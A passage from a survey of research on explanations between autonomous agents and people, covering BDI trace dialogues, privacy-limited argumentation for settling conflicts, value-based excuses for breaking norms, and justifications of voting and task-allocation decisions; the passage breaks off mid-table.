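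To prevent such misunderstandings, Beaumont, Yan and Collier propose an ontology, a shared vocabulary that defines kinds of things and how they relate in a form programs can process. Its most general terms would label a plan a "how", a goal a "wish", a rule a "constraint", and a belief or an action a "what". More specific terms would cover BDI agents, and the most detailed would cover particular programming languages such as Jason and ASTRA. Two agents would use the most detailed terms they had in common. Two ASTRA agents could discuss the inner workings of ASTRA, while a BDI agent and an agent built on a language model might share only the general terms.

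As of October 2025, this ontology listed categories but not the relations between them. It also doesn't specify what the contents of a belief mean, which is the harder half of the problem. If A labels "pedestrian at crosswalk" as a belief, B can determine what part the phrase played in A's reasoning, but not whether A classifies a cyclist pushing a bicycle as a pedestrian. Beaumont and colleagues acknowledge that the contents of beliefs may need a shared vocabulary too, and that meaning could be lost or distorted in translation.

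*Agent-Based Explanations in AI* (Ciatto, Schumacher and colleagues, 2020) uses *I*<sub>A</sub>(*X*) to denote how easily agent A can interpret an object *X*, on a scale from 0 to 1. To explain *X* is to produce another object, *X′*, that is easier to interpret, so that *I*<sub>A</sub>(*X′*) > *I*<sub>A</sub>(*X*). This inequality can hold for the agent giving the explanation but not for the agent receiving it. Ciatto and colleagues suggest that the two agents then talk until they understand each other, as people would.

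### Finding where two accounts diverge

Dennis and Oren (2022), in *Explaining BDI agent behaviour through dialogue*, set out rules, first published in 2021, for a conversation that explains an agent's behaviour. Each party has a trace, its own version of how the same BDI program ran. The trace gives the program's perceptions, beliefs, chosen plan and actions at each moment. One party is usually the agent itself, and the other is someone who expected it to act differently. They reveal their traces to each other piece by piece, and each keeps a record of what the other has committed to.

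The conversation starts with the question of why the agent did or didn't do something at a particular time. A party explains an action by naming the plan that produced it, a plan by naming the beliefs that triggered it, and a belief by citing the observation or earlier plan it came from. The other party can accept an answer, question it or make a conflicting claim. They stop when they agree or when they reach a difference that they can't trace any further back. The difference may be that one of them doesn't know the plan, that they rank two plans differently, or that they observed different things.

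In one of Dennis and Oren's examples, a Mars rover stops at a waypoint instead of driving on to its drilling site. The questioner asks why it didn't move at time 17, and the rover asks why it should have. The questioner cites a plan with three conditions: the rover is at the waypoint, it has the goal of reaching the drilling site, and the terrain is safe. The rover agrees that the first two were met. It takes the two parties twelve messages to find that they disagree about the third. The questioner thinks the terrain had been safe since time 6, while the rover says it had been unsafe since time 15, when it perceived the danger.

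Dennis and Oren proved that the conversation always ends, because the why-questions lead to earlier and earlier moments and the trace has a beginning. They also proved that if the traces contain different actions at some moment, some dialogue reaches the root of the difference. In the worst case, the number of messages grows in proportion to *g* × *T* × *k*, where *g* is the number of conditions in a plan, *T* the number of moments and *k* the number of plans. Dennis and Oren therefore advise the parties to question only what they disagree with.

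The method has been run only between software agents, in a Python program that labels one of them "human". Dennis and Oren chose their examples from a large number of dialogues, many of which contained digressions that would seem redundant to a person. They left user testing for future work.

Another of their examples shows a gap in the rules. A robot at a storage site, such as one for nuclear waste, inspects the barrels when the questioner expected it to inspect the walls. The robot's program ranks the two tasks equally, but the questioner thinks walls come first and says so, which ends the dialogue. The robot can now identify the mistake, but the questioner, who wanted the explanation, still can't. Dennis and Oren say the robot could easily pass this on, but their rules don't include that step or cover how either party revises its beliefs afterwards.

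The main obstacle for the two cars is that B would need its own version of A's program, which is plausible if one manufacturer made both cars but much less so if different manufacturers did. The dialogue also resolves only disagreements about what happened and why. When agents disagree about what to do next because their aims conflict, they need arguments like those used by Parsons and colleagues' home-improvement agents.

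### Explaining before a deadline

An explanation that takes twelve messages is fine for an engineer studying yesterday's mission, but it may arrive too late for a car, which covers about 14 metres every second at 50 km/h. In *In-time Explainability in Multi-Agent Systems*, Alzetta, Giorgini and colleagues (2020) knew of no earlier attempt to make agents deliver explanations on time.

They trace the problem to two separate traditions in engineering. Designers of real-time systems can guarantee that a task finishes by its deadline, but only if they know in advance what situations the system will face. BDI agents choose among plans as circumstances change and can give reasons for their choices, but most agent platforms ignore deadlines when they pick the next task. Putting a BDI agent on top of a real-time system wouldn't solve this, because the agent's reasoning, including its explanations,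 could still be late.

Alzetta and colleagues would instead have the real-time system schedule explanation as one of its tasks. The agent would have a rough estimate of how much time and computing an explanation takes, and would cut detail to fit what is available, while always giving at least a basic reason. Car A might send "pedestrian" at once, then send the chain of belief, goal and intention after both cars have stopped.

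A conversation is harder to schedule than a single message because its length depends on the other agent's questions. Asking a question can also delay the agent that asks. Winikoff and colleagues describe how the standard question messages in Jason's family of languages suspend the plan that sent them until a reply arrives, so B should brake before asking. Alzetta and colleagues don't settle what an agent should do when an explanation misses a critical deadline, because a tight schedule leaves little time for a second attempt. Their paper is a roadmap and doesn't include an implementation.

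### When one agent has several components

Car A has so far been a single program, but a real driverless car combines several, which may work on different principles. Winikoff (2024), in *Towards Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems*, imagines an investigator asking a car why it didn't stop before it hit a pedestrian. The sensing component might detect an obstacle but decide against stopping because another car is close behind. It then passes the problem to a component with rules for common situations, which decides against changing lanes. A planner then concludes that slowing down and hitting the obstacle is the least bad option. The investigator discovers that the image-processing software did not recognise the pedestrian as human, because the packages they were carrying obscured them.

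The planner can't explain this accident from its own records. Winikoff proposes giving each component its own recorder and explainer agent, with a single interface agent to pass questions to the right explainer. Answers would include references to other components. For example, the planner's answer could refer the investigator to the sensing component for the claim that the obstacle wasn't human, and the interface would send the next question there. The interface would also keep a model of what the questioner already knows and shorten answers accordingly, which the rules in *AgentSpeaX* don't do. Winikoff designed this for people, but Car B could in principle use the same interface to ask its question.

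This architecture is a proposal too, and Winikoff lists several unsolved problems. Software can tag each action with the component that chose it, which helps answer "Why did you do X?" An action that was not taken has no tag, so the explainers would have to work out which component could have chosen Y to answer "Why didn't you do Y?" Some actions result from several components interacting, with none solely responsible. A full record might be too large to store, and investigators could rely on it only if nobody could tamper with it.

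### Agents without explicit goals

All these methods work best when an agent has explicit beliefs, goals and plans to record. If Car A had been trained to drive by reinforcement learning, its log might contain a camera image and the command to brake, with only numbers in between. Omicini wants trained agents to have explanation modules too, but he doesn't describe how to build one.

Ciatto and colleagues formalise an approach that replaces the learned model *M* with a model *M′* that is easier to interpret, such as a decision tree. On a chosen set of inputs, the difference between the two models' outputs must stay below a small threshold, δ. Suppose a tree brakes in the same recorded situations as A's network, using the rule "brake if there is a person on the crosswalk". B can use that rule to predict what A will do, but the rule may fit past cases without being the real reason A brakes,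 like the false battery explanation in the hospital corridor.

Agents that use language models to plan can write down their goals and plans in readable form. Winikoff and colleagues warn that such plans lack a stable symbolic structure, which makes it harder to trace an action to its causes. Dennis and Oren's dialogue, for example, relies on a fixed library of plans that both parties can compare. Language-model agents can also explain themselves in ordinary language, which might make a special ontology unnecessary, but a fluent explanation may not match what produced the action.

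## Settling conflicts by giving reasons without revealing everything

In Dennis and Oren's dialogue, two agents reveal as much of their records as they need to find where they differ. Agents with competing interests may not want to reveal that much, just as Alice might not want the taxi app to tell Bob about her 8 o'clock class.

Researchers have tried two ways of settling conflicts with less disclosure. One limits how much private information each agent may reveal in a dispute, so an agent sometimes has to give way even though it still has a good argument. In the other, an agent that breaks a norm gives a reason to excuse itself but leaves out private facts that have no bearing on what either side cares about.

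### Rules as arguments

Unlike the home-improvement agents, two agents that want the same seat or the same right of way can't both get what they want. In *Culture-Based Explainable Human-Agent Deconfliction*, Raymond, Gunes and Prorok (2019) settle such disputes with an argumentation framework, a structure that Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995. It consists of a set of arguments and a set of attacks, where the attack (*x*, *y*) means that argument *x* defeats argument *y*. The mathematics doesn't depend on the content of the arguments.

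A set of arguments defends an argument if it contains an answer to every attack on that argument. The set is admissible if none of its members attack one another and it defends them all. Roughly, an admissible set is a position that someone could hold consistently and defend against every objection.

In a traffic example, one vehicle claims the right of way. "I am an ambulance" and "I am a fire engine" both defeat that claim, and "I am an ambulance" also defeats "I am a fire engine". A fire engine therefore has priority over an ordinary car, but if it objects to an ambulance's claim, the ambulance can defeat the objection by replying "I am an ambulance". If "I am a fire engine" defeated "I am an ambulance" instead, fire engines would have priority over ambulances.

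Raymond and colleagues use the word "culture" for a framework that all the agents share. It contains the rules and priorities that everyone accepts, including arguments that apply only in some situations. Each argument therefore comes with a test of whether a particular agent can use it at that moment. Only an ambulance passes the test for "I am an ambulance". In the hospital corridor, the norm that samples go before linen would become the argument "I am carrying samples and you aren't", which defeats "I should go first".

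A dispute between two agents starts when one makes a claim. They then take turns, and each reply must attack the other agent's last argument. Neither agent may repeat an argument or use one that an earlier argument already defeats. The agent that runs out of replies loses, and the arguments exchanged explain the result.

### A seat on the bus

The 2019 method assumed that agents know everything about each other and can argue for as long as they like. *Agree to Disagree* (Raymond, Malencia and colleagues, 2021) drops both assumptions. In its example, two bus passengers, Belle and Cadence, want the same priority seat. They agree that an older person has a better claim, and that a more serious health condition outweighs age. But neither knows the other's age or health, so neither can tell who should get the seat.

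Raymond and colleagues avoid this problem by splitting each argument into a hypothesis and a verified fact. Belle can't say "I am older than you", but she can say "I may be older than you, I am 60". She has to include her own age, because otherwise the two could exchange unsupported guesses forever. Cadence knows her own age, so she can check the hypothesis. If she is 67, she can reply with the verified fact that she is older, which means revealing her age too. Alternatively, she can argue from her health instead. In this version, an agent's arguments attack only the other agent's arguments, because Belle's poor health, for example, is no objection to her own claim based on age.

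Every argument has a privacy cost, and every agent has a privacy budget. An agent can't use an argument that would bring its total privacy cost in the dispute above its budget.

Suppose Belle and Cadence each have a budget of 7 points. Claiming the seat uses no points, revealing an age uses 2, and revealing a health condition uses 5. Belle is 60 and has a sore knee. Cadence is 52 and has a heart condition.

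Cadence claims the seat. Belle replies that she may be older and gives her age, a 2-point disclosure. Cadence is younger and can't dispute this, so she says that she may be more seriously ill and mentions her heart, a 5-point disclosure. Belle compares this with her knee and has no answer. Cadence gets the seat with Belle's agreement, and Belle never has to mention her knee. The two disclosures total 7 points, half the total for full disclosure.

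Now suppose each has a budget of only 4. The dispute starts the same way, but mentioning her heart would exceed Cadence's budget. She has to give way, even though she has an argument that Belle couldn't have answered. Raymond and colleagues call this outcome agreeing to disagree. The loser tolerates the result without accepting that it is right.

The budget counts only what an agent states, so it can leave out what the other side infers from silence, as in Zar and colleagues' analysis of the taxi app. If Belle knows the costs and the budget, she can work out that Cadence isn't over 60, because the budget would have allowed Cadence to say so. She may also suspect that Cadence has a health condition she doesn't want to discuss.

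### Fair outcomes and outcomes that seem fair

Cadence's second dispute goes wrong in two ways. The wrong person gets the seat, and the loser has reason to think so. Raymond and colleagues measure the two separately, using three possible verdicts on the same dispute:

- *φ* is the winner that the dispute actually produces.
- *ω* is the winner that the shared rules would pick if everyone knew everything.
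- *ω*<sub>p</sub> is the winner that one of the agents would pick, knowing everything about itself but only what the other has disclosed.

The objective fairness loss is 0 if *φ* = *ω* and 1 otherwise. An agent's subjective fairness loss is 0 if *φ* = *ω*<sub>p</sub> and 1 otherwise. With budgets of 4, the objective loss is 1 because the rules favour Cadence, and her subjective loss is 1 because she knows she has an unanswered argument.

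Objective and subjective loss can also differ. If Belle had a more serious heart condition than Cadence but hadn't mentioned it, Belle would be the right winner, so the objective loss would be 0. Cadence's subjective loss would still be 1, because nothing Belle had said would have shown Cadence that the result was fair.

Raymond and colleagues prove that both losses are zero for every pair of agents if four conditions hold. First, every agent has a large enough budget to disclose everything and does so. Second, with full information, the procedure for settling disputes picks the agent that should win under the rules. Third, with full information, every agent agrees with that outcome. Fourth, if every individual dispute ends correctly, the state of the whole group counts as fair. Given this fourth condition, similar losses for the whole group are also zero.

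The proof is short because its conditions assume most of the conclusion, and Raymond and colleagues say that the losses reach zero "definitionally". The theorem is useful mainly for isolating the effect of privacy. If agents share rules, apply them properly and accept the results, any remaining unfairness must come from what they keep to themselves. The theorem doesn't establish how much unfairness a given budget causes, or how an agent should use its budget.

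### Which reason to give first

Raymond and colleagues studied those questions by simulating disputes under 1,900 random cultures. Each culture had 50 arguments, about 400 attacks, and 50 agents with random characteristics. Each argument used up 1 to 20 points of an agent's budget, and the agents argued in pairs at every budget from 0 to 59 points.

The agents used one of four strategies for choosing a reply: pick at random, pick the argument that revealed the least, pick the one that attacked the most other arguments (the "offensive" strategy), or pick the one that the fewest others attacked (the "defensive" strategy). Every strategy did badly with budgets near zero, because the agents could hardly say anything, and all did similarly well with large budgets. With budgets in between, the defensive strategy produced the least unfairness of both kinds. An argument with few attackers is more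 likely to end the dispute before the agent has to reveal more. In a further test of about 10 million dialogues without budget limits, agents using the defensive strategy also revealed less by the end.

Large budgets eliminated subjective unfairness but left some objective unfairness. The study counted a defeat as subjectively unfair only if the loser still had an argument that its budget didn't allow it to use, so this kind necessarily disappeared once budgets covered every argument. Raymond and colleagues attribute the remaining errors mainly to their standard of correctness, under which a claim stands only if it survives every possible objection. When each agent has some winning arguments, that standard always favours the one resisting the claim, even if the two swap roles. But a dialogue follows a single line of argument and may never reach the decisive objection, so an agent that should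 have won can run out of replies and accept defeat.

Raymond and colleagues also tried the method on simulated speedboats. In each trial, eight boats set off from either end of a stretch of water 20 km long and 2 km wide and had to avoid one another in the middle. Their culture had 13 grounds for priority, from the age of the boat to a head of state on board. Revealing that a boat belonged to the coast guard carried no penalty, while the penalty was 10 points for revealing an emergency such as a fire and 20 for revealing an undercover operation.

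Here the points stood for the time a boat needs to get clearance to disclose something, so a long argument left less room to turn. The boats began to argue when they came within 1,000 metres of each other. If each had a budget of *g* and they spent *z* points between them, the loser began to turn at a distance of

*r* = 1000 − (*z* / 2*g*) × 900 metres.

In the main comparison, 2*g* was 60, so every point used up 15 metres. A dispute that used 20 points left 700 metres, and one that used up both budgets left 100. Two boats heading straight for each other, each at its top speed of 30 metres a second, would cover 700 metres in about 12 seconds and 100 metres in less than 2.

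Raymond and colleagues ran the simulation 100 times with each strategy. They measured how rough the ride was and compared each boat's path with two hypothetical ones: the path it would have taken if all the boats had known everything about one another from the start, and the path it would have taken if it had refused to give way whenever it lost only because its budget ran out. The offensive and defensive strategies did about equally well. Both gave smoother rides and paths closer to those with full information, and both almost eliminated subjective unfairness.

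Choosing the least sensitive argument did worse than choosing at random on almost every measure. In the random cultures, an argument's sensitivity was unrelated to its strength, but on the boats the strongest arguments tended to be the most sensitive. If a boat with a fire on board mentions the fire at once, it gives up 10 points of privacy, and only a prime minister or head of state on the other boat outranks an emergency. If it argues first from its current task (3 points) and then from its military rank (8 points), it may still have to mention the fire, for a total of 21 points. An agent that tries to protect its privacy one step at a time can therefore reveal more.

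The link between strength and sensitivity also suggests that a tight budget does the most harm to agents whose best argument is private. Cadence loses the seat because her strongest reason also uses the most points, while a healthy passenger of 60 can make her whole case with 2 points. In these experiments both sides always had the same budget, and Raymond and colleagues leave unequal budgets for later work.

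### When reasons help people

Unlike agents, people can't instantly check a culture of 13 rules. In 2019, Raymond and colleagues tested whether reasons helped 35 students and university staff in a computer game called Busy Barracks. The player steered a military officer across a grid past eight simulated agents. Whenever two paths crossed, the rules determined who had priority. Moving and taking time both used fuel, and a collision used as much as five moves.

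Each player had two, four or nine rules on paper and played twice with the same rules, once with hints and once without. The software produced each hint by running a dispute between the player and the other agent in the background. The hint gave the winning argument and one it had beaten. For instance, a player might learn that they had priority because they were on a task and the other agent wasn't, even though the other agent had a higher rank.

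Players scored better with hints when they had nine rules, but worse when they had two. Nine of the 12 people with nine rules said they relied mainly on the hints, while six of the 11 with two rules found them useless. One possible reason is that reading a hint takes time, which used up fuel in this game, and a player with two rules can work out the answer just as quickly. The groups were small, so it is uncertain how many rules there must be before hints are worthwhile.

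The players could already see each agent's characteristics and intended path, so a hint revealed nothing private and only saved them from applying the rules themselves. The study therefore shows that reasons can help people predict who will give way, but not that people who lose a dispute find the result fairer when they hear why.

Raymond's doctoral thesis, *Explanations for Autonomous Agents* (2022), concludes that a system's complexity is a determining factor in whether explanations help people. It also reports that when agents trained by reinforcement learning could see only part of their surroundings, exchanging explanations made their collective behaviour more robust and effective.

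### Excuses for breaking a norm

Cultures work only if everyone accepts the same rules. Many norms are looser, and an agent may have a good reason to break one. *Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2024) simulates agents that break norms and then explain why to whoever is watching.

Tzeng and colleagues built a framework called Exanna for agents that choose which of their reasons to share. In their example, an office worker doesn't wear a mask during a pandemic. She could tell a colleague that the risk of infection in the office is low and that masks give her eczema. If both of them care mainly about health, the low risk may be enough, and she can keep her skin condition to herself. An Exanna agent shortens its explanation according to what it and its listener value, while Winikoff's contrastive explanations leave out what the question doesn't ask about.

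Tzeng and colleagues compare Exanna with two earlier systems whose agents withheld nothing. In the system by Ajmeri and colleagues (2018), agents justified themselves by revealing their full circumstances, so that others could see the situation from their point of view. In the system by Agrawal and colleagues (2022), agents learned explicit rules of behaviour and gave the relevant ones as reasons. Neither system took the agents' values into account.

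In this work, a value is a lasting motivation such as health or freedom. Each agent gives its values weights that add up to 1. By trial and error, it also learns rules such as "if there is no risk of infection and I am with a colleague, don't wear a mask". It creates new rules by adding, removing and recombining conditions, and favours those that predict its rewards accurately. If a general rule predicts better than a more specific one, the agent drops the specific one.

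To explain an action, the agent combines the conditions of the rules that fit its situation and recommend that action. It then deletes any private condition that is irrelevant to both its own values and the observer's. Suppose the conditions are that there is no risk, that the agent dislikes masks and that it is with a colleague. The risk matters to agents that value health, and the dislike matters to those that value freedom, which here means following one's own preferences. If both agents value health, the explanation can leave out the dislike, and if both value freedom, it can leave out the risk. If one values health and the other values freedom, both conditions stay in, so agents reveal more to each other when their values differ.

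The observer judges the reason by adding the disclosed facts to its beliefs and working out what it would have done in the same situation. It accepts the reason if its own rules lead to the same action and rejects it otherwise. The first agent receives a reward for acceptance or a penalty of the same size for rejection, ranging from 0.25 when the observer is a stranger to 1 when it is a relative. This idea of acceptance is narrow, because an Exanna agent can't conclude, as people often do, that it would have acted differently but that the other's reason was fair enough.

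### What the mask simulation found

Tzeng and colleagues simulated three societies of 200 agents. In each one, half the agents cared only about health and half only about freedom. The agents moved between homes, offices, parties, a park and a hospital, and decided whether to wear a mask when they met someone. Agents in the Share-All society revealed everything about their situation, much as in the work of Ajmeri and colleagues. Agents in the Share-Rules society gave the rules behind their decision, much as in the work of Agrawal and colleagues. Agents in the third society used Exanna. Each simulation ran 10 times for 30,000 steps.

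| Average result | Share-All | Share-Rules | Exanna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion of reasons accepted | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Social experience, from −3 to 3 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Proportion of private information kept | 0 | 0.00001 | 0.25 |
| Departure from the agent's own goal, from 0 to 1 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

Social experience combines what agents gain from their own actions with the feedback they get from others. It improved more clearly than the share of reasons accepted, which rose by only two percentage points.

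Tzeng and colleagues nevertheless describe the effect on acceptance as large. They use Glass's Δ, which divides the difference between two averages by the comparison group's standard deviation, a measure of how much its results vary. Because the results varied so little in these simulations, even a tiny difference can count as a large effect.

The effect sizes for acceptance also look wrong. The paper gives 1.80 for the comparison with Share-All and 3.11 for the comparison with Share-Rules, and it gives exactly the same pair for social experience. The rounded averages and standard deviations allow a rough check:

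| Measure | Compared with Share-All | Compared with Share-Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | 0.02 / 0.02 = 1.0 | 0.02 / 0.01 = 2.0 |
| Social experience | 0.11 / 0.06 ≈ 1.8 | 0.08 / 0.02 = 4.0 |
| Printed for both measures | 1.80 | 3.11 |

The figure 1.80 fits social experience well and acceptance poorly. Rounding could explain the other mismatches, including 3.11 for social experience, and it leaves a small chance that the printed values for acceptance are correct. The same repeated pair appears in an earlier table in Tzeng's 2023 dissertation, *Understanding the Interplay of Social Signals and Values in Norm Emergence*. In an additional experiment in the 2024 paper, the two measures have different effect sizes, as one would expect. Most likely, someone copied the social-experience figures into the row for acceptance. The averages don't depend on this, and the gain in acceptance is small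 either way.

The privacy result probably follows from the design of the simulation. If agents meet at random, about half the meetings are between agents with different values, who leave nothing out of their reasons. In the other half, the agents share a value and leave out whatever relates to the other value. If a reason contains two private conditions, one about risk and one about preference, they withhold one of them. The average proportion withheld across all meetings is then 0.25, exactly the figure that Tzeng and colleagues report. A society with more values, or with a different mix of agents, would give a different number.

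It is also doubtful that Exanna agents did better because their reasons were more convincing. They 

met with more disapproval at first than agents in the other societies did. Some of those that valued freedom then began to act against their own preferences. Their average departure from their goals was 0.09, compared with 0.06 in the other two societies, and the agents that valued health became happier with the behavior they saw. Tzeng and colleagues counted a rule as a norm once more than 90% of agents had adopted it, and every norm they list requires wearing a mask. Part of the improvement therefore came from agents that started wearing masks instead of giving reasons for not wearing them.

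Tzeng and colleagues see this flexibility as a benefit because it reduces conflict, but whether it is one depends on the norm. Someone who dislikes masks but wears one in a hospital is being considerate, while someone with eczema who gives up explaining and puts one on has lost something that isn't visible in the average.

In the additional experiment, agents gave a weight of 0.7 to one value and 0.3 to the other. They accepted about 63% of reasons with Exanna, compared with 61% with Share-All and 60% with Share-Rules. With only five runs, the difference from Share-All wasn't statistically significant. Social experience was again clearly better with Exanna, at 0.65 compared with 0.53 and 0.52.

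### What each method takes for granted

The two methods rely on different kinds of common ground.

| | *Agree to Disagree* | Exanna |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | All agents share one set | Each agent learns its own |
| Knowledge of the other agent | Only what it discloses | Its values, from the start |
| Honesty | Agents don't lie | Observers believe what they hear |
| Limit on disclosure | Each fact has a cost, within a fixed budget | Agents leave out private facts unrelated to either side's values |
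| Result | One agent gets what both wanted | The observer rewards or penalises the agent |

Shared rules are a reasonable assumption on the road or at sea, where an authority writes them and everyone has to learn them. The assumption is less plausible among strangers on a bus. Belle might think that age should count for more than health, and then even full disclosure would not make her accept the result. The theorem excludes this case by requiring all agents to accept the outcome once they know everything.

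Exanna doesn't need shared rules, but it assumes that agents can recognise what others value. Tzeng and colleagues list values among an agent's private information, so their agents can keep some private facts hidden only because others already know their values. Otherwise, an agent would have to guess its listener's values or ask about them. If it guessed wrong, it might leave out the reason that would have persuaded the listener and reveal one that didn't matter.

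Both assume that agents are honest, and both would reward an agent that lied. For example, a passenger who invented a heart condition would get the seat.

The methods could also make up for each other's weaknesses. Exanna treats all private facts alike, so it reveals a relevant medical condition as readily as a relevant dislike of masks. Tzeng and colleagues name loss of privacy as the next thing to account for, and Raymond and colleagues' point system already provides a way to represent it. An agent that used both methods could work out which reasons its listener would care about, then give the least sensitive one that is strong enough to settle the conflict.

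## Justifying a joint decision to the people it binds

In an election, a work rota or a plan for a fleet of robots, a voting rule or a program combines everyone's wishes and announces a result that some people didn't want. Suryanarayana, Sarne and Kraus (2022), in *Explainability in Mechanism Design*, a survey of explanations for group decisions, point out that a rejected loan applicant can learn what to change before applying again. The losing side in a group decision usually can't, because the result also depends on what everyone else wants, but the system can still give them a reason to accept the result.

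One way to justify a joint decision is to show that it satisfies a principle of fairness, but this is weak support if the principle also allows other outcomes. In an example from the survey, three housemates share a flat that rents for $3. Each values a different room at $3 and the other two at nothing. If the first housemate pays the whole rent and the others pay nothing, the division is "envy-free", meaning that nobody would rather have another person's room at that person's price. The first housemate pays $3 for a room they value at $3, and would gain nothing by moving to a free room they value at nothing. But charging everyone $1 is also envy-free, and most people would find it much fairer.

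### Deriving a winner from principles

A stronger justification shows that its principles allow only one outcome. In *Automated Justification of Collective Decisions via Constraint Solving*, Boixel and Endriss (2020) define a justification of an election result as a set of general principles and the steps that lead from them to the result.

Suppose two people vote on three options. The first ranks *a* over *b* over *c*, and the second ranks *b* over *a* over *c*. Boixel and Endriss justify a tie between *a* and *b* as follows:

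1. Both voters prefer *a* to *c*. An option shouldn't win if everyone prefers the same alternative to it, so *c* is out.
2. If *a* and *b* swap names, the first voter's ballot turns into the second's and the second's into the first's. A fair rule treats all options alike, so if *a* won before the swap, *b* must win after it.
3. A fair rule also treats all voters alike, so it doesn't matter who cast which ballot. The election after the swap is therefore the same as the one before, and *a* and *b* must both win or both lose.
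4. Something has to win, so both do.

Anyone who accepts these principles has to accept the tie, whichever voting rule they would have chosen.

Boixel and Endriss also require that the principles come from a list the audience accepts, that each step apply one of them to particular ballots, and that no step be superfluous. At least one voting rule must satisfy all the chosen principles at once, because otherwise someone could derive any result from contradictory principles. Boixel and Endriss prove that, under this condition, one set of principles can never justify two different results for the same votes.

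Different sets of principles can still favour different results. Suppose two voters rank *a* over *b* over *c*, and a third ranks *b* over *c* over *a*. A majority prefers *a* to each of the other options, so *a* wins under the Condorcet principle, which requires choosing such an option. The Borda rule gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place, so *a* and *b* tie at four points.

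A justification also needn't mention the rule that picked the winner. Boixel and Endriss imagine a professional society that elects its president by a rule few members understand. The election committee could justify the result from other principles members find more convincing. This might be a sound justification without being a faithful explanation, and a committee that chooses its principles after seeing the votes can pick ones that favour its preferred candidate. In another of their examples, which avoids this problem, the staff of a research centre rank the principles in advance and, for each decision, adopt whatever outcome the best set of principles can justify. The justification is then also a faithful explanation, because it produced the decision.

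### Finding the steps

Boixel and Endriss's program searches for a justification using proof by contradiction. It lists every election the voters could have held, including those in which only some of them vote, and treats the winners of each as unknown. Two voters and three options give 48 possible elections. The program turns each application of a principle into a constraint on the unknown winners, then adds the constraint that the real election did not have the result in question. If no choice of winners satisfies all the constraints, the result follows from the principles. The program then looks for a contradictory set of constraints that would become consistent if any one were removed, and these constraints supply the steps of the justification.

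The imaginary elections are useful because some of them have obvious winners. Suppose two voters rank *a* over *b* over *c*, and a third ranks *c* over *b* over *a*. If only the first had voted, *a* would have won. If only the other two had voted, all three options would have tied because the rankings are opposites. Under the reinforcement principle, if two separate groups have any winners in common, exactly those options should win when the groups vote together. Only *a* wins in both groups, so *a* should win the real election.

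Three people can rank three options in 216 ways. In 204 of these, one option beats each of the others by a majority, and in 168 of those cases the program could justify that winner without using the Condorcet principle. In the other 12, the majority preferences form a cycle, with each option beating one rival and losing to the other, and the only result the program could justify was a three-way tie. Finding all the minimal justifications for a single result took between 5 and 30 minutes when the program had 342 possible elections to consider.

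In *A Graph-Based Algorithm for the Automated Justification of Collective Decisions*, Nardi, Boixel and Endriss (2022) made the search more efficient by adding the imaginary elections gradually. They tested the method on elections with up to 12 voters and three options, or up to eight voters and four options. In *A Calculus for Computing Structured Justifications for Election Outcomes*, Boixel, Endriss and de Haan (2022) worked on arranging the steps so that people can read them.

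Better algorithms cannot make every justification quick to find or check. In *On the Complexity of Finding Justifications for Collective Decisions* (2021), Boixel and de Haan proved that both finding and checking a justification take exponential time in the worst case if the principles are stated in general terms. To check one, it is necessary to show that no voting rule could obey the steps and give a different result, and that some rule obeys all the principles in every possible election. Both parts are hard. Listing every relevant application of the principles in advance makes both tasks easier, but they remain at least as hard as any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. These are worst cases, and a voter can follow the four steps above without a computer.

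### How long a justification has to be

*Abductive and Contrastive Explanations* (2024) traces this line of research to a 2016 paper by Cailloux and Endriss, who showed how to justify any result of the Borda rule but did not establish how many steps a justification would take. In *Explainable Voting* (2020), Peters, Procaccia and colleagues proved that the number of steps needed grows no faster than *m*², where *m* is the number of options.

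The Borda winner depends only on the margin by which voters prefer one option to the other in each pair. With *m* options, there are *m*(*m* − 1)/2 pairs. The method of Peters and colleagues combines simple elections with obvious winners into an imaginary election with the same margins as the real one, up to a common multiple. It then uses reinforcement and related principles to derive the winner of the combined election. Adding voters can change the margins but not the number of pairs, so the justification for the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, which had more than 3,000 voters, is barely longer than one for an example with eight voters.

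Peters and colleagues also proved that, with these principles, a justification can't be much shorter. In almost every large random election, the number of steps must grow in proportion to *m*². With too few steps, some other voting rule could be consistent with every step and still produce a different winner. A number of steps proportional to *m* is enough for two simpler rules: plurality, where the option with the most first places wins, and approval voting, where people vote for every option they find acceptable.

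The difference hardly matters when friends choose among five restaurants, because these form only 10 pairs. But Peters and colleagues mention a system that uses the Borda rule to choose which of several hundred charities receives donated food. Three hundred charities form 44,850 pairs, and nobody would read a justification that long. Plurality would be easier to justify in this sense, but Peters and colleagues consider it a bad way to choose because it often selects poor options.

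Researchers have since turned to other kinds of election. *Explaining Tournament Solutions with Minimal Supports* (2025) and *Characterizing Necessary Losers to Explain Tournaments Solutions* (2026) cover tournaments, which compare options in pairs, and *Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (2026) covers elections that choose several winners.

### Answering a counter-proposal

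Someone who dislikes a work rota is more likely to ask why a colleague couldn't take one of their tasks than which principles require the rota. Zahedi, Sengupta and Kambhampati (2020), in *Why didn't you allocate this task to them?*, designed a program to answer the first question.

The program uses data on how burdensome each task would be for each team member, for example in time. It simulates a negotiation in which it makes the first offer and the members take turns proposing alternatives. Anyone can reject an offer, but the next one may be worse for them. The program works backwards from the last possible offer to find an allocation that everyone would accept because nobody expects to gain by rejecting it.

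Real team members know their own costs but can only guess at their colleagues', so they may still object. In one example, the program gives tasks 1, 3 and 4 to one person and tasks 2 and 5 to another. The second person proposes keeping only task 5. The program replays the negotiation from that proposal with everyone's true costs, showing who would reject each offer and what they would propose instead. Let *o* be the original allocation, *ô* the one that the replayed negotiation reaches, and *C* the cost to the person objecting. The replay refutes the proposal if

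*C*(*ô*) ≥ *C*(*o*).

The person would have at least as much work as before. The refutation in this example takes three steps and reveals only the costs that matter to those steps.

Zahedi and colleagues argue that a refutation always exists, because otherwise the program would already have chosen the better allocation. Their proof is only a sketch, and it doesn't fully explain why the replay couldn't end better for the person who objected. The replay is a different negotiation, since it leaves out the original allocation and starts from a different offer. "Fair" here means only that a person couldn't get a better deal that the others would accept, so the work may still be unevenly shared.

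To test the explanations, Zahedi and colleagues asked 38 students to imagine dividing three tasks in a restaurant kitchen and five in a class project. Most thought the program's allocation was fair. Those who preferred a different allocation rated three answers to their objection, each on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Answer | Kitchen: easy to understand | Kitchen: convincing | Project: easy to understand | Project: convincing |
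|---|---|---|---|---|
| The others would reject your idea, and the team might do worse | 4.5 | 2.33 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
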